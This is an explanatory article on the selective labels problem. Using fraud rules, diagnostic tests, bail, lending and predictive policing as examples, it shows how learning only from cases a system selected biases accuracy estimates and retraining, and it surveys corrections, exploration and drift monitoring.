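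The successes may also be weak evidence of the employer's skill. If 80% of applicants would do the job well, then eight out of ten hires would succeed even if the interviewer chose them by tossing a coin. To find out whether the interviews help, the employer would have to compare these hires with the people it rejected. Einhorn and Hogarth added that acting on a judgement can make it seem better than it was by improving the outcome, for instance when an employer trains the people it hires.

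The bank's investigators are in much the same position. Each month they confirm 820 frauds that the rule caught, but they never see the 1,180 it missed. Their experience gives them good reason to trust a flag, but no reason to assume that an unflagged case is legitimate.

### How much the labels leave open

Even without any information about the 97,220 payments the rule let through, the bank can calculate the rule's highest and lowest possible sensitivity. If all of those payments were honest, the rule caught every fraud, and its sensitivity is 100%. If all of them were fraudulent, its sensitivity is 820 / 98,040, or 0.8%. Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds. They are too wide to be useful here, but they are all the bank can conclude from the labels without further assumptions.

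Waiting for more labels of the same kind does not narrow the bounds. After ten years, the bank would know the rule's precision very accurately but would still know nothing about the payments the rule let through. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example of the same problem. Labels exist for a quarter of a population, and half of the labelled cases are bad. One rule calls every case harmless and another calls every case bad, so each is wrong on half the labelled cases. The first rule is wrong about 12.5% of the population if all the unlabelled cases are harmless, and about 87.5% if they are all bad. The second rule's error rates are the reverse. More data from the labelled quarter cannot show which rule is better.

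To narrow the bounds, the bank needs an assumption or a new source of information. The table adds assumptions and sources to the example one at a time.

| What the bank adds | Possible misses | Possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 97,220 | 0.8% to 100% |
| Fraud is no more common among payments let through than among flagged ones | 0 to 28,676 | 2.8% to 100% |
| Customers report 300 frauds that the rule missed | 300 to 28,676 | 2.8% to 73% |
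| At most 2% of the payments let through are fraudulent | 300 to 1,944 | 30% to 73% |

The first assumption is only that the rule does no worse than chance. It is easy to accept but hardly helps, because a rule that flagged 2.78% of payments at random would also catch 2.78% of the fraud. The customer reports are solid evidence, but they can only lower the upper bound. Only the 2% limit raises the lower bound by much, from 2.8% to 30%, and the bank would need a good reason to believe it. An estimate from the time of approval is not enough, because the question is whether fraud has changed since then.

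### Verification bias and its correction

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. In a screening programme everyone has the test, but doctors perform biopsies mainly on people with an abnormal result. Begg and Greenes published a statistical correction for this bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer.

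| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan identified 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. This figure is too high because most patients with a normal scan, including those with a missed cancer, never had a biopsy. The correction assumes that cancer is as common among the patients without a biopsy as among those with one, provided that their scan results were the same. Of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan, 12.5% found cancer, so the correction assigns 50 cancers to the 400 patients with normal scans. In general,

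corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of biopsies in each group that found cancer. The result is 66.7 / 116.7, or 57%. The estimate of specificity, the share of healthy patients with a normal scan, rises from 58% to 91%. A scan that seemed very sensitive and not very specific turns out to be the reverse.

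Statisticians call the assumption *missing at random*. It means that among patients with the same scan result, the choice of whom to biopsy does not depend on who has cancer. Doctors easily break this assumption when they choose patients by their symptoms. Suppose they biopsied the 40 patients with normal scans because those patients had worrying symptoms, and only 2% of the other 360 had cancer. The scan would then have missed about 12 cancers instead of 50, and its sensitivity would be about 85%. If nothing is known about the patients without a biopsy, sensitivity could be anywhere from 12% to 94%.

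De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers cannot test the assumption with the data they have, because it concerns information they did not record. They also explain that precision is more robust than sensitivity because it is unbiased, even without a correction, when only the test result determines who gets verified. If doctors also take other information into account, precision can be wrong too.

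The corrected sensitivity can also change a lot with a few more or fewer misses when a study finds only a small number. In the example, finding two cancers instead of five after a normal scan would raise it from 57% to 77%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none to 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no misses. A single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%. In a larger study of heart scans, which found 32 misses, a few more or fewer would have changed the corrected sensitivity by only about three percentage points.

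The bank cannot use the correction because it has verified none of the payments it let through, so p₂ in the formula would be zero divided by zero. Verifying a handful would help very little. If the bank checked 40 at random, it would probably find no fraud and estimate a sensitivity of 100%.

A bank might instead use customer complaints as labels for the payments it let through, but a fraudulent payment may draw no complaint. De Groot and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while those who passed were due to get a phone call 7 to 10 days later, which can miss a fracture that an X-ray would show. Some patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and a correction using their results lowered the estimated share of passing patients who had no fracture to below the desired 97%. A bank that treats every payment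 without a complaint as honest can likewise overestimate the share of honest payments among those it let through.

### Labels that disappear because a rule works

Selective labels can also make a good rule look bad. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) showed this in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, using records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics. They trained three models to predict whether common blood tests would give abnormal results. When a model's prediction was nearly certain, the clinician would get an alert advising against ordering the test.

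If clinicians follow this advice, only the hard cases keep their labels. In a simulation with tests from 2020, the AUROC calculated from the remaining labels was up to 20% lower than the true AUROC. A hospital that relied on this figure might have withdrawn a model that was working as intended.

Corbin and colleagues also simulated a remedy in which the software withholds some alerts at random. If it withholds 5% of them, the analysis counts each test that goes ahead as a result 20 times. This recovered the true AUROC in the simulation, although the estimates became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank.

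Another of their simulations shows that how cases are selected for labelling determines which measure goes wrong. The model was perfectly calibrated, and its sensitivity and precision were both 75%. When hard cases were more likely to have labels, both measures appeared to be about 63%, but calibration still looked right. When bad cases were twice as likely as harmless ones to have labels, sensitivity stayed at 75%, precision appeared to be 86%, and calibration looked wrong. A reviewer therefore has to know why some cases have labels before deciding which figures to trust.

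### When doctors know something the model does not

Correcting for verification bias requires a record of everything that influenced which cases were chosen. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies what can happen without that record in the diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms of the syndrome clearly, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the arteries of the heart.

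The researchers used emergency department records from an American hospital. The records included 4,818 ECGs from 2,157 patients who underwent catheterisation within ten days, and 102,925 ECGs from 42,671 patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers trained three ECG models on only the catheterised patients to predict whether doctors would insert a stent or perform bypass surgery within ten days.

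Among catheterised patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients had no catheterisation result, so the researchers checked whether the models predicted major cardiac events, such as a heart attack or death, within 30 days. The AUROCs for these patients were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, which means the models tended to give higher scores to patients at lower risk.

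Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. Doctors often send a patient with an alarming ECG for catheterisation because of the ECG alone. They send a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result, so that patient is quite likely to be ill. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore become a sign of disease. A model given only the ECG learns this pattern, but it does not hold among patients whom doctors had no reason to test.

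To test this explanation, the researchers trained separate models for different forms of the disease, using ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had had their coronary arteries examined. They then applied these models to the untested American patients. The three models for heart attacks that tend to show on an ECG, at least in part, reached AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. A model for all forms combined had an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than chance.

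The results fit the explanation but do not prove it. The first three models had to predict one outcome in tested patients and another in untested ones. Doctors may also avoid operating on frail patients, who are more likely to die, so a model that learned to predict operations could give low scores to people at high risk. The unstable angina model scored only 0.402 for cardiac events even among the American patients who *had* undergone catheterisation, so moving from tested to untested patients cannot account for the whole reversal.

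A simulation isolates the mechanism better because the researchers knew the true status of every case. When 70% of the disease was undetectable from the model's inputs and doctors chose whom to test largely by other signs, the AUROC among untested patients fell to 0.378. The researchers then reweighted the tested patients to resemble the untested ones. Reweighting on the model's inputs alone made no difference, but adding the information that only the doctors had raised the AUROC to 0.638. A hospital could make this second correction only if it had recorded why doctors ordered each test.

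### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

One way to work around missing reasons is to use differences in how people decide. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method for this, called contraction, and uses bail decisions to illustrate the problem. Judges release some defendants before trial and detain others, and only those released can fail to appear in court.

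Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 fail to appear. To test a prediction rule, an analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and removes the 200 whom the rule considers riskiest. This leaves 700, as many as the strict judge released. Because all 700 were released, the analyst knows whether each one appeared and does not have to guess the outcome for anyone in detention. If 90 of them failed to appear, the rule would have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

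Contraction makes an unfair comparison if the court sends more dangerous defendants to the strict judge. It also cannot assess a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and its results are unreliable if that judge decided few cases. The method counts the lenient judge's 100 detentions as the rule's own, so if the rule would have released many of those people, it tests a combination of the judge's decisions and the rule's.

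Chen and colleagues formalize the idea further by treating the assignment of judges as an *instrument*, something that affects who receives a label but is unrelated to the outcome itself. Because assignment is random, both judges see the same kind of defendants. The strict judge's records alone put the share of defendants who would fail to appear if released between 12% and 42%, because nobody knows what the 300 detained defendants would have done. The lenient judge's records put it between 18% and 28%. Leaving chance aside, the true share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 18% and 28%.

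An exact figure requires the stronger assumption that the defendants whose release depends on the judge are as risky, on average, as all defendants with the same recorded features. The lenient judge released 200 more people and had 60 more failures to appear, a rate of 30%. If the assumption held, 30% of all defendants would fail to appear if released, including 300 of the lenient judge's 1,000. Only 180 of the people this judge released failed to appear, so the other 120 would have to be among the 100 detained. That is impossible, so the assumption is false in this example. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong and derive bounds for cases where they fail.

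A locked rule usually removes the variation that these methods need. If the bank applies one threshold to every payment, no payment below the threshold had a chance of being judged under a stricter version of the rule. Agreement between decision-makers does not help much either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from cases on which experts agree. As Chen and colleagues describe it, this means assuming a bad outcome for people whom several experts consistently reject. That assumption may be partly justified when the experts judge independently, but a locked rule gives the same decision every time even when it is wrong, so its consistency does not show that its decisions are right.

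### Assumptions that are only partly true

An analyst can assume that the unlabelled cases differ from the labelled ones by a limited amount, which is a stronger assumption than none at all but weaker than assuming that labels are missing at random. Mansouri expresses the limit as a number, Γ. Among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of a bad outcome for unlabelled cases are at most Γ times the odds for labelled cases, and at least 1/Γ times. If half of the labelled cases are bad and Γ is 2, between one third and two thirds of the unlabelled ones are bad. If Γ is 1, labels are missing at random. The analyst cannot determine the right value of Γ from the data and has to justify it from other knowledge.

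The method then gives the full range of losses that fit both the labels and the limit. Mansouri applies it to the average loss among the worst-predicted cases, which matters when a few large errors cause most of the harm. The method also identifies which missing labels would narrow the range most relative to the cost of obtaining them. In an experiment that hid known loan outcomes, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random. The comparison used a fixed model and a fixed loss cut-off, and the ordering depends on the chosen value of Γ being right.

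Bounds can sometimes be enough to make a decision without an exact figure. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) examine whether an institution could replace its current rule with one that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair. They treat a rule as fairer when the shares of each group receiving a given decision are more similar. In some cases, they can construct a replacement that is better whatever the missing labels turn out to be. An institution could then justify the change without knowing the accuracy of either rule. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its applications to real data are still in preparation.

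Liu and colleagues can obtain an exact answer only if labels are missing at random and there is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label. Mansouri's bounds also require overlap, because the limit Γ compares unlabelled cases with labelled ones that have the same features. A fixed threshold breaks this condition because every payment above it receives a label and none below it does. The bank therefore has no labelled payments to compare with the ones it let through. Reweighting the flagged payments cannot provide that comparison, but checking a random sample of the unflagged ones can.

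## What happens when a system learns only from cases it selected

A locked rule does not learn, but its owner eventually replaces it, usually with a rule fitted to data from the old rule's decisions. A lender fits its new credit model to the loans it made under the old one. A bank fits its new fraud model to the payments its investigators checked. This creates a loop in which the rule selects cases, only those cases get labels, the owner refits the rule to the labels, and the new version selects the next cases. Some organisations repeat this loop every day and others every few years. Either way, a new version can repeat the old one's mistakes, because the cases that would reveal them never enter the data.

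### A good group that never gets another chance

Suppose a lender tries out each new group of customers, such as people in a particular trade, by lending to ten of them. It continues only if at least eight repay. If 90% of the group would repay in the long run, there is still a 7% chance that fewer than eight of the first ten will. The lender then stops lending to the group, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

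A group in which only 60% would repay has a 17% chance of passing the same test. But the lender then keeps lending to it and discovers the mistake from the new loans, because about 40 of the next 100 will default. The table shows what happens to 1,000 groups of each kind.

| | Good groups (90% repay) | Bad groups (60% repay) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups tried | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions after ten loans | 70 refused | 167 accepted |
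| Still wrong after 100 more loans to each accepted group | About 70 refused | Almost certainly none |

The lender started with more than twice as many wrong acceptances as wrong refusals, but only the wrong refusals remain. It now lends only to groups that repay well, so it has no obvious reason to doubt its method.

Checking more often makes the lender more likely to exclude a good group. If the lender recalculated the repayment share after every loan, a good group with eight repayments out of ten would be excluded if the eleventh borrower defaulted, because its share would fall to 8/11, or 73%. The chance of wrongly excluding a good group would rise from 7% to 9% after one more loan. A trial of 100 loans would reduce that chance to less than one in 1,000, but a bad group would produce about 40 defaults instead of four.

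Even a large trial cannot help if the group changes afterwards. Suppose the lender rightly refused a group with a repayment rate of 60%, and wages in that trade then rose until 95% would repay. The lender's records on the group still contain only the old loans, so it could refit its model every month and get the same answer. The lender would find out if a group it accepts got worse, because the defaults would soon appear in its records, but it has no such way to discover that a group it refuses has improved.

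Once a bank's fraud-screening model stops flagging a type of payment, investigators stop labelling those payments, so the model cannot learn from their work that fraud has returned.

### How an exclusion starts

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) calls this pattern *censoring*. A system censors a kind of case if it never accepts one, and so never gets a label for one, however often its owner retrains it. Censoring is not necessarily a mistake, since the refused applicants might have defaulted, but the lender cannot tell whether they would have.

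The paper describes four causes: unrepresentative training data, uneven data quality, operational changes and distribution shift. In its example of poor data quality, 70 out of 100 people in a group would repay, but the records wrongly show 40% of those repayments as defaults, so only 42 people appear to have repaid. A model that accepts only groups with a repayment rate above 50% rejects this one, and better record-keeping later will not help because there are no new loans to record.

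Even a simple operational change, such as a stricter threshold during a recession, could have a permanent effect when the lender meant it to be temporary. In a simulation with a single adjustment at the start, every later model kept refusing the affected group.

The researchers also simulated eight artificial lending markets. They removed every good example of one group from the first training set, then let the model approve applicants and refitted it after each round. Retraining alone never solved the problem. In one market, the model approved 0% of the group, compared with 58.6% when the first training set was complete. In another, it approved 0.4%, compared with 65.5%. Measuring performance only on accepted applicants hid the problem because it made the model look better than it was.

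### Police patrols that follow their own records

A feedback loop can also distort decisions without excluding anyone at the start. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that decides each day whether to send a police officer to area A or area B. It represents the crime records as an urn, with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. The software draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate in each area, which favours the software.

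If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends only on the starting balls and luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, from all patrols in A to all in B. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols eventually go to B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

This happens because the urn counts crimes, not crimes per patrol, so a patrol that finds nothing has no effect on it. Suppose 800 patrols in A find 80 crimes and 200 patrols in B find 22. Crime is more frequent in B, but A has nearly four times as many records and so will get more patrols.

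With such similar crime rates, this model approaches the extreme outcome for unequal areas very slowly. For the ratio of A's records to B's to halve, the number of records from B must grow about 2,000-fold. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the small difference in crime.

Crime reports from residents can weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run split when the software uses both these reports and the crimes that officers find. The table applies the formula to the rates of 10% and 11%.

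| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% (A's true share of crime) |

Giving residents' reports even a small weight keeps the software from abandoning A completely, but some distortion remains as long as it also uses the officers' own discoveries. The formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. If people in one area are less willing to call the police, the reports will add their own bias. The researchers also propose correcting the software's inputs so that it can learn the true crime rates.

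### Retraining that moves away from the correct model

People may also change their behaviour in response to a model, as when fraudsters split their payments to avoid a bank's rule. *Performative prediction* is the study of such effects. Earlier work in this field found that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, meaning one that best fits the population it produces. This requires that the population react only mildly to changes in the model, that the loss function be mathematically well behaved, and that every case get a label.

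Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can fail badly when only accepted cases get labels, even if the population does not react at all. Their counterexample has two types of applicant. For 90% of them x = −1, for the other 10% x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, which can be anywhere from 0 to a maximum B. It predicts that an applicant will repay with probability

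1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

and the lender accepts everyone with a probability of at least 50%. Training minimises the log loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. If the lender had labels for everyone, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

This rises with θ, so the best model has θ = 0. It predicts 50% for all applicants and accepts them all.

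If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it refuses the 90% of applicants with x = −1 and observes repayment only for the other 10%, who all repay. The loss on these applicants is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so the first retraining moves θ to B. θ then stays there, as far from the correct value as possible. If B is 5, the model gives a repayment probability of 99.3% to the accepted applicants and 0.7% to the refused ones, who would all have repaid.

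The counterexample depends on a very restricted model. With only one parameter, the two predicted probabilities of repayment always add up to 100%, so every repayment by one type counts as evidence that the other type won't repay. A more flexible model could have predicted that everyone repays. The example proves that retraining can go completely wrong, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

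To handle the missing labels, the paper proposes that the lender use the real outcome for each accepted applicant and set lower and upper limits on the probability of repayment for each refused one. The lender then trains the model on a smoothed version of the worst loss possible within those limits. If the limits are right and the earlier conditions on the population and the loss hold, the retrained model stays within a bounded distance of the stable one, though it may never settle. For logistic regression, the bound grows with the share of applicants refused and with the width of the limits.

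Even with this guarantee, a small error in θ can cause a large error in the lender's decisions. In the counterexample, with limits of 0% and 100%, which require no knowledge, the remedy sets θ to about 0.105 instead of B. That is close to the correct value of 0, but because it is still positive, the lender continues to refuse 90% of the applicants. If the lender knew that at least 12% of the refused type would repay, the remedy would return θ to 0, and the lender would accept everyone.

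Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose accepted applicants with a credit score of 50 repay 60% of the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. Refused applicants with a score of 40 must then repay between 50% and 70% of the time. The lender cannot learn this maximum rate of change from accepted applicants alone, because the repayment rate might change much faster among the people it refuses.

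The system could estimate the maximum used in the remedy by asking an expert or accepting some applicants at random. In a simulated lending market where the true maximum was 0.15 on the paper's scale, a cautious upper estimate averaged 0.457 with 200 random acceptances and 0.207 with 10,000. The remedy still worked almost as well as retraining with every label when it used an estimate of 0.287, from 2,000 random acceptances. Ordinary retraining on accepted applicants did worse, and adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped.

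### Fraud investigators' feedback and late labels

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how card companies get labels from both their investigators and cardholders' complaints. Each day, a model ranks the company's authorised payments, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. The cardholders' answers provide labels almost at once. The other payments stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes them or enough time passes for the company to treat them as genuine.

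The investigators' labels are recent and verified, but they mostly cover payments the model had already flagged as suspicious. The late labels cover every payment but may be out of date. They also mark a fraudulent payment as genuine if both the model and the cardholder missed it, so the next model learns to treat such payments as normal.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), an earlier paper by the same group, tested whether to combine the two kinds of labels in one training set. The researchers used 21.8 million payments by European cardholders from 2013 and early 2014, and 7.6 million from later in 2014, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. In the experiments, investigators checked 100 payments a day, and the late labels arrived after seven days. The table gives the share of these 100 daily alerts that were fraudulent.

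| Training data | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| All labels in one set | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| One model for each source, predictions averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

In the combined set, a week of investigators' labels covers only 700 payments, compared with roughly 2.5 million that have late labels, so the investigators' labels have little influence. Training a separate model on the investigators' labels and averaging the two models' predictions gives those labels half the weight in the result. The comparison includes the effects of the loop, because each system received investigators' labels only for its own alerts.

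These gains are in precision, and most fraud still went undetected at this stage. The 2013 data contained about 304 frauds a day, so 70 correct alerts caught about 23% of them, compared with 19% for the combined set.

The 2017 paper extended the work to more than 75 million payments and found that a model trained only on the investigators' labels was good at picking out the most suspicious payments but by far the worst at ranking payments overall. The model had learned to distinguish fraud from false alarms among suspicious payments, but its training data included few ordinary ones.

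Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct the investigators' labels by reweighting, which gives less weight to the kinds of payment most likely to be selected. This lowered precision. The payments most likely to be selected are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction reduced the influence of the cases the model needed to learn from. The same correction worked when the researchers drew a training sample at random from payments above €500, because selection then depended only on the amount.

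### Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders can't observe whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. *Reject inference* assigns outcomes to these applicants and includes them in the training data. In a simple version, the lender fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to predict whether the rejected ones would have repaid, and fits a new model to both groups.

Adding a model's predictions for rejected applicants to the lender's data does not, on its own, add information about repayment. Suppose the model predicts that 400 of 2,000 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The lender adds 400 defaults and 1,600 repayments to its data, and the new model again estimates a default rate of about 20% for these applicants, whether the true rate is 5% or 50%.

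Reject inference therefore depends on an assumption that connects accepted and rejected applicants. One common method, augmentation, gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. This works if labels are missing at random, but not if loan officers rejected people for reasons they did not record, such as a worrying interview.

A method based on the work of the economist James Heckman allows for unrecorded reasons behind a lender's decisions. It uses one equation for acceptance and another for repayment, and assumes that the unrecorded influences on the two follow a joint normal distribution. If these influences are correlated, the method corrects the repayment equation with a term based on each applicant's chance of acceptance. But the lender has to trust that this distribution also holds for applicants whose repayment it has never observed.

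The evidence for these methods was weak, at least up to 2020. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviewed earlier studies and found that none of those using augmentation had significantly reduced the selection bias or improved the model. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefit questionable and adds that when rejection depends on unrecorded information, the method relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether the resulting model is appropriate.

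Some results are more favourable. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi (2019) changes how the model labels rejected applicants and how the lender retrains it, and reports better results than earlier methods on a real credit data set. Kozodoi also proposes a way to compare methods without treating the guessed outcomes as true. Because the improvement was measured on only one data set, it is unclear whether it would carry over to other lenders, who may reject people for different reasons.

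People easily mistake a model's guesses for evidence. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small businesses in Malaysia, applied a model built from approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The model classified 256 of them as high risk and none as low risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections were based on genuine credit risk. The result shows that the rejected firms looked like approved firms with poor repayment records. But none of the 264 received a loan, so the test cannot show whether the model was right about them. The model's classifications could match the original decisions because both contain the same mistake.

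### Why some exploration is necessary

To find out about the cases it would normally refuse, a lender has to accept some of them. Computer scientists study this as the *apple tasting* problem, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A worker sorts apples by their appearance and can learn whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the worker never finds out about the second kind. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) applies the problem to fraud, where a company must investigate a payment to learn at once whether it is genuine.

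Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give a simple case in which exploration is unavoidable. A worker sorts apples of infinitely many kinds, only one of which is good, and does not know which. If someone revealed whether each apple was good, the worker could throw apples away until the first mistake and would then know the good kind. Without that help, a worker who never tastes an apple could keep throwing away good ones for ever.

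Suppose the worker tastes a random share p of T apples. This means tasting at most about pT rotten apples, and throwing away about 1/p good ones before tasting the first. The total,

pT + 1/p,

is smallest when p = 1/√T, which gives 2√T mistakes. With 10,000 apples, the worker should taste 1% of them and can expect at most about 200 mistakes, compared with as many as 10,000 without tasting. Raman and colleagues prove that in this problem every method's mistakes must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to √T.

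Other problems are easier. If only one kind of apple is rotten, the worker can taste everything and will make only one mistake. If there is a limited list of possible rules for telling good apples from rotten ones, the worker can explore by tasting any apple that at least one remaining rule calls good. Each mistake then eliminates at least one rule, so the mistakes eventually stop.

Both of these solutions assume that one of the possible rules is always right. Raman and colleagues show that when labels are noisy, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule must grow at least in proportion to √T for any problem with something to learn. All these results also compare the worker with a single fixed rule. If the good kind of apple can change, as when a refused group of borrowers becomes more reliable, old tastings stop being useful and the worker has to keep exploring.

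The exploration must be deliberate, but it does not have to be random if the only goal is learning. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) shows that when the labels contain no noise, a method without randomness can learn whatever a random one can, though it may make more mistakes.

*Algorithmic Censoring* simulated exploration in lending. In the market where the excluded group's approval rate was 0.4%, accepting 1% of refused applicants at random raised that rate to 14.9%. Favouring the applicants with the lowest scores raised it to 22.9%, because the model was most wrong about them. Combining random acceptance with advice to refused applicants on how to qualify raised it to 50.6%, compared with 65.5% in the system without the original exclusion. The simulation assumed everyone followed the advice, which real applicants may be unable or unwilling to do.

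Exploration can also harm people. A borrower whom the lender accepted at random may default and end up with a worse credit record. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject exploration as impractical in fraud detection. They argue that investigators have time for only a few checks and would ignore requests to look at payments that are probably genuine. Each such check would also replace a check on a suspicious payment. But the company could replace only the least suspicious of its 100 daily alerts. If the model ranks payments reasonably well, that alert is less likely to be fraudulent than the average one, so in the 2013 data each exploratory check would have meant missing fewer than 0.7 frauds on average.

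## What can be detected without labelling new cases

Exploration has drawbacks, and labels often arrive late. But an organisation records the inputs of every case, including those its rule does not select. Many organisations therefore monitor these inputs and treat a large change as a warning that the rule may have become less accurate.

If a credit model predicts default within 12 months, the lender can't compare its predictions with outcomes until those 12 months have passed. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that banks meanwhile test whether their current customers still resemble the ones they built the model on.

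The lender can check for change without labels by comparing a recent sample with a reference sample, usually kept from the time of validation. It calculates a distance, a number that is close to zero when the samples are alike and grows as they diverge. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

### The population stability index

The usual distance in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts divide an input, or the model's score, into groups. If group i had a share q_i of the cases in the reference sample and has a share p_i now,

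PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i / q_i).

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The table applies the formula to two changes at the bank. In the first, foreign payments double, as described earlier. In the second, customers start paying by phone instead of with the physical card, which in this example affects neither the fraud rate nor the rule's errors.

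| | At approval | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign payments | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Domestic payments | 90% | 80% | 0.012 |
| PSI for destination | | | 0.081 |
| Paid by phone | 30% | 60% | 0.208 |
| Paid with the card | 70% | 40% | 0.168 |
| PSI for payment method | | | 0.376 |

The bank gets an alarm about the phones, which do no harm, but none about the foreign payments, even though errors now cost 62% more. The PSI measures only how far the shares have moved, not how well the rule works in each group.

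The conventional thresholds are also the same for every sample size. With ten equal groups and 100 recent customers, the PSI averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, and more than a third of readings exceed 0.1. With 100,000 payments, chance adds almost nothing to the PSI, so the same threshold can miss a real change. Suppose the 1,000 new frauds a month from the earlier example all go to one type of online shop, whose share of payments rises from 1% to 2%. The PSI is only 0.007, but the rise from 1,000 payments to 2,000 can't be chance, since the monthly number would normally vary by only about 30.

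An analyst can instead simulate many samples from the original proportions and set the threshold just above what chance produces. This would detect the new fraud, but in large samples it also flags trivial differences. Du Pisanie and colleagues find some merit in both approaches.

They also describe a shift caused by measurement. A credit model might treat more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everybody, every customer gains an enquiry without becoming any riskier. The PSI cannot distinguish this from a real change in the customers. du Pisanie and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis, but the owner of a locked rule would want to be alerted to them, because the rule would start refusing people for an enquiry they did not cause.

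### Comparing whole cases

The PSI usually covers one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. If foreign payments and night-time payments each stay the same share of all payments, but foreign payments now mostly happen at night, the PSI for each input is still zero.

A *classifier two-sample test* compares old and recent cases on all the inputs together. The analyst marks each case as "old" or "recent", trains a model on part of the data to tell the two apart, and tests it on the rest. The marks depend only on dates, so they are always available. If half the test cases are old and nothing has changed, the model should be right about half the time. With 2,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 52% is unlikely to be chance. The doubling of foreign payments would allow an accuracy of 55%, and the switch to phones 65%. The test would therefore detect both changes, but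 accuracy would be higher for the switch to phones, which is harmless.

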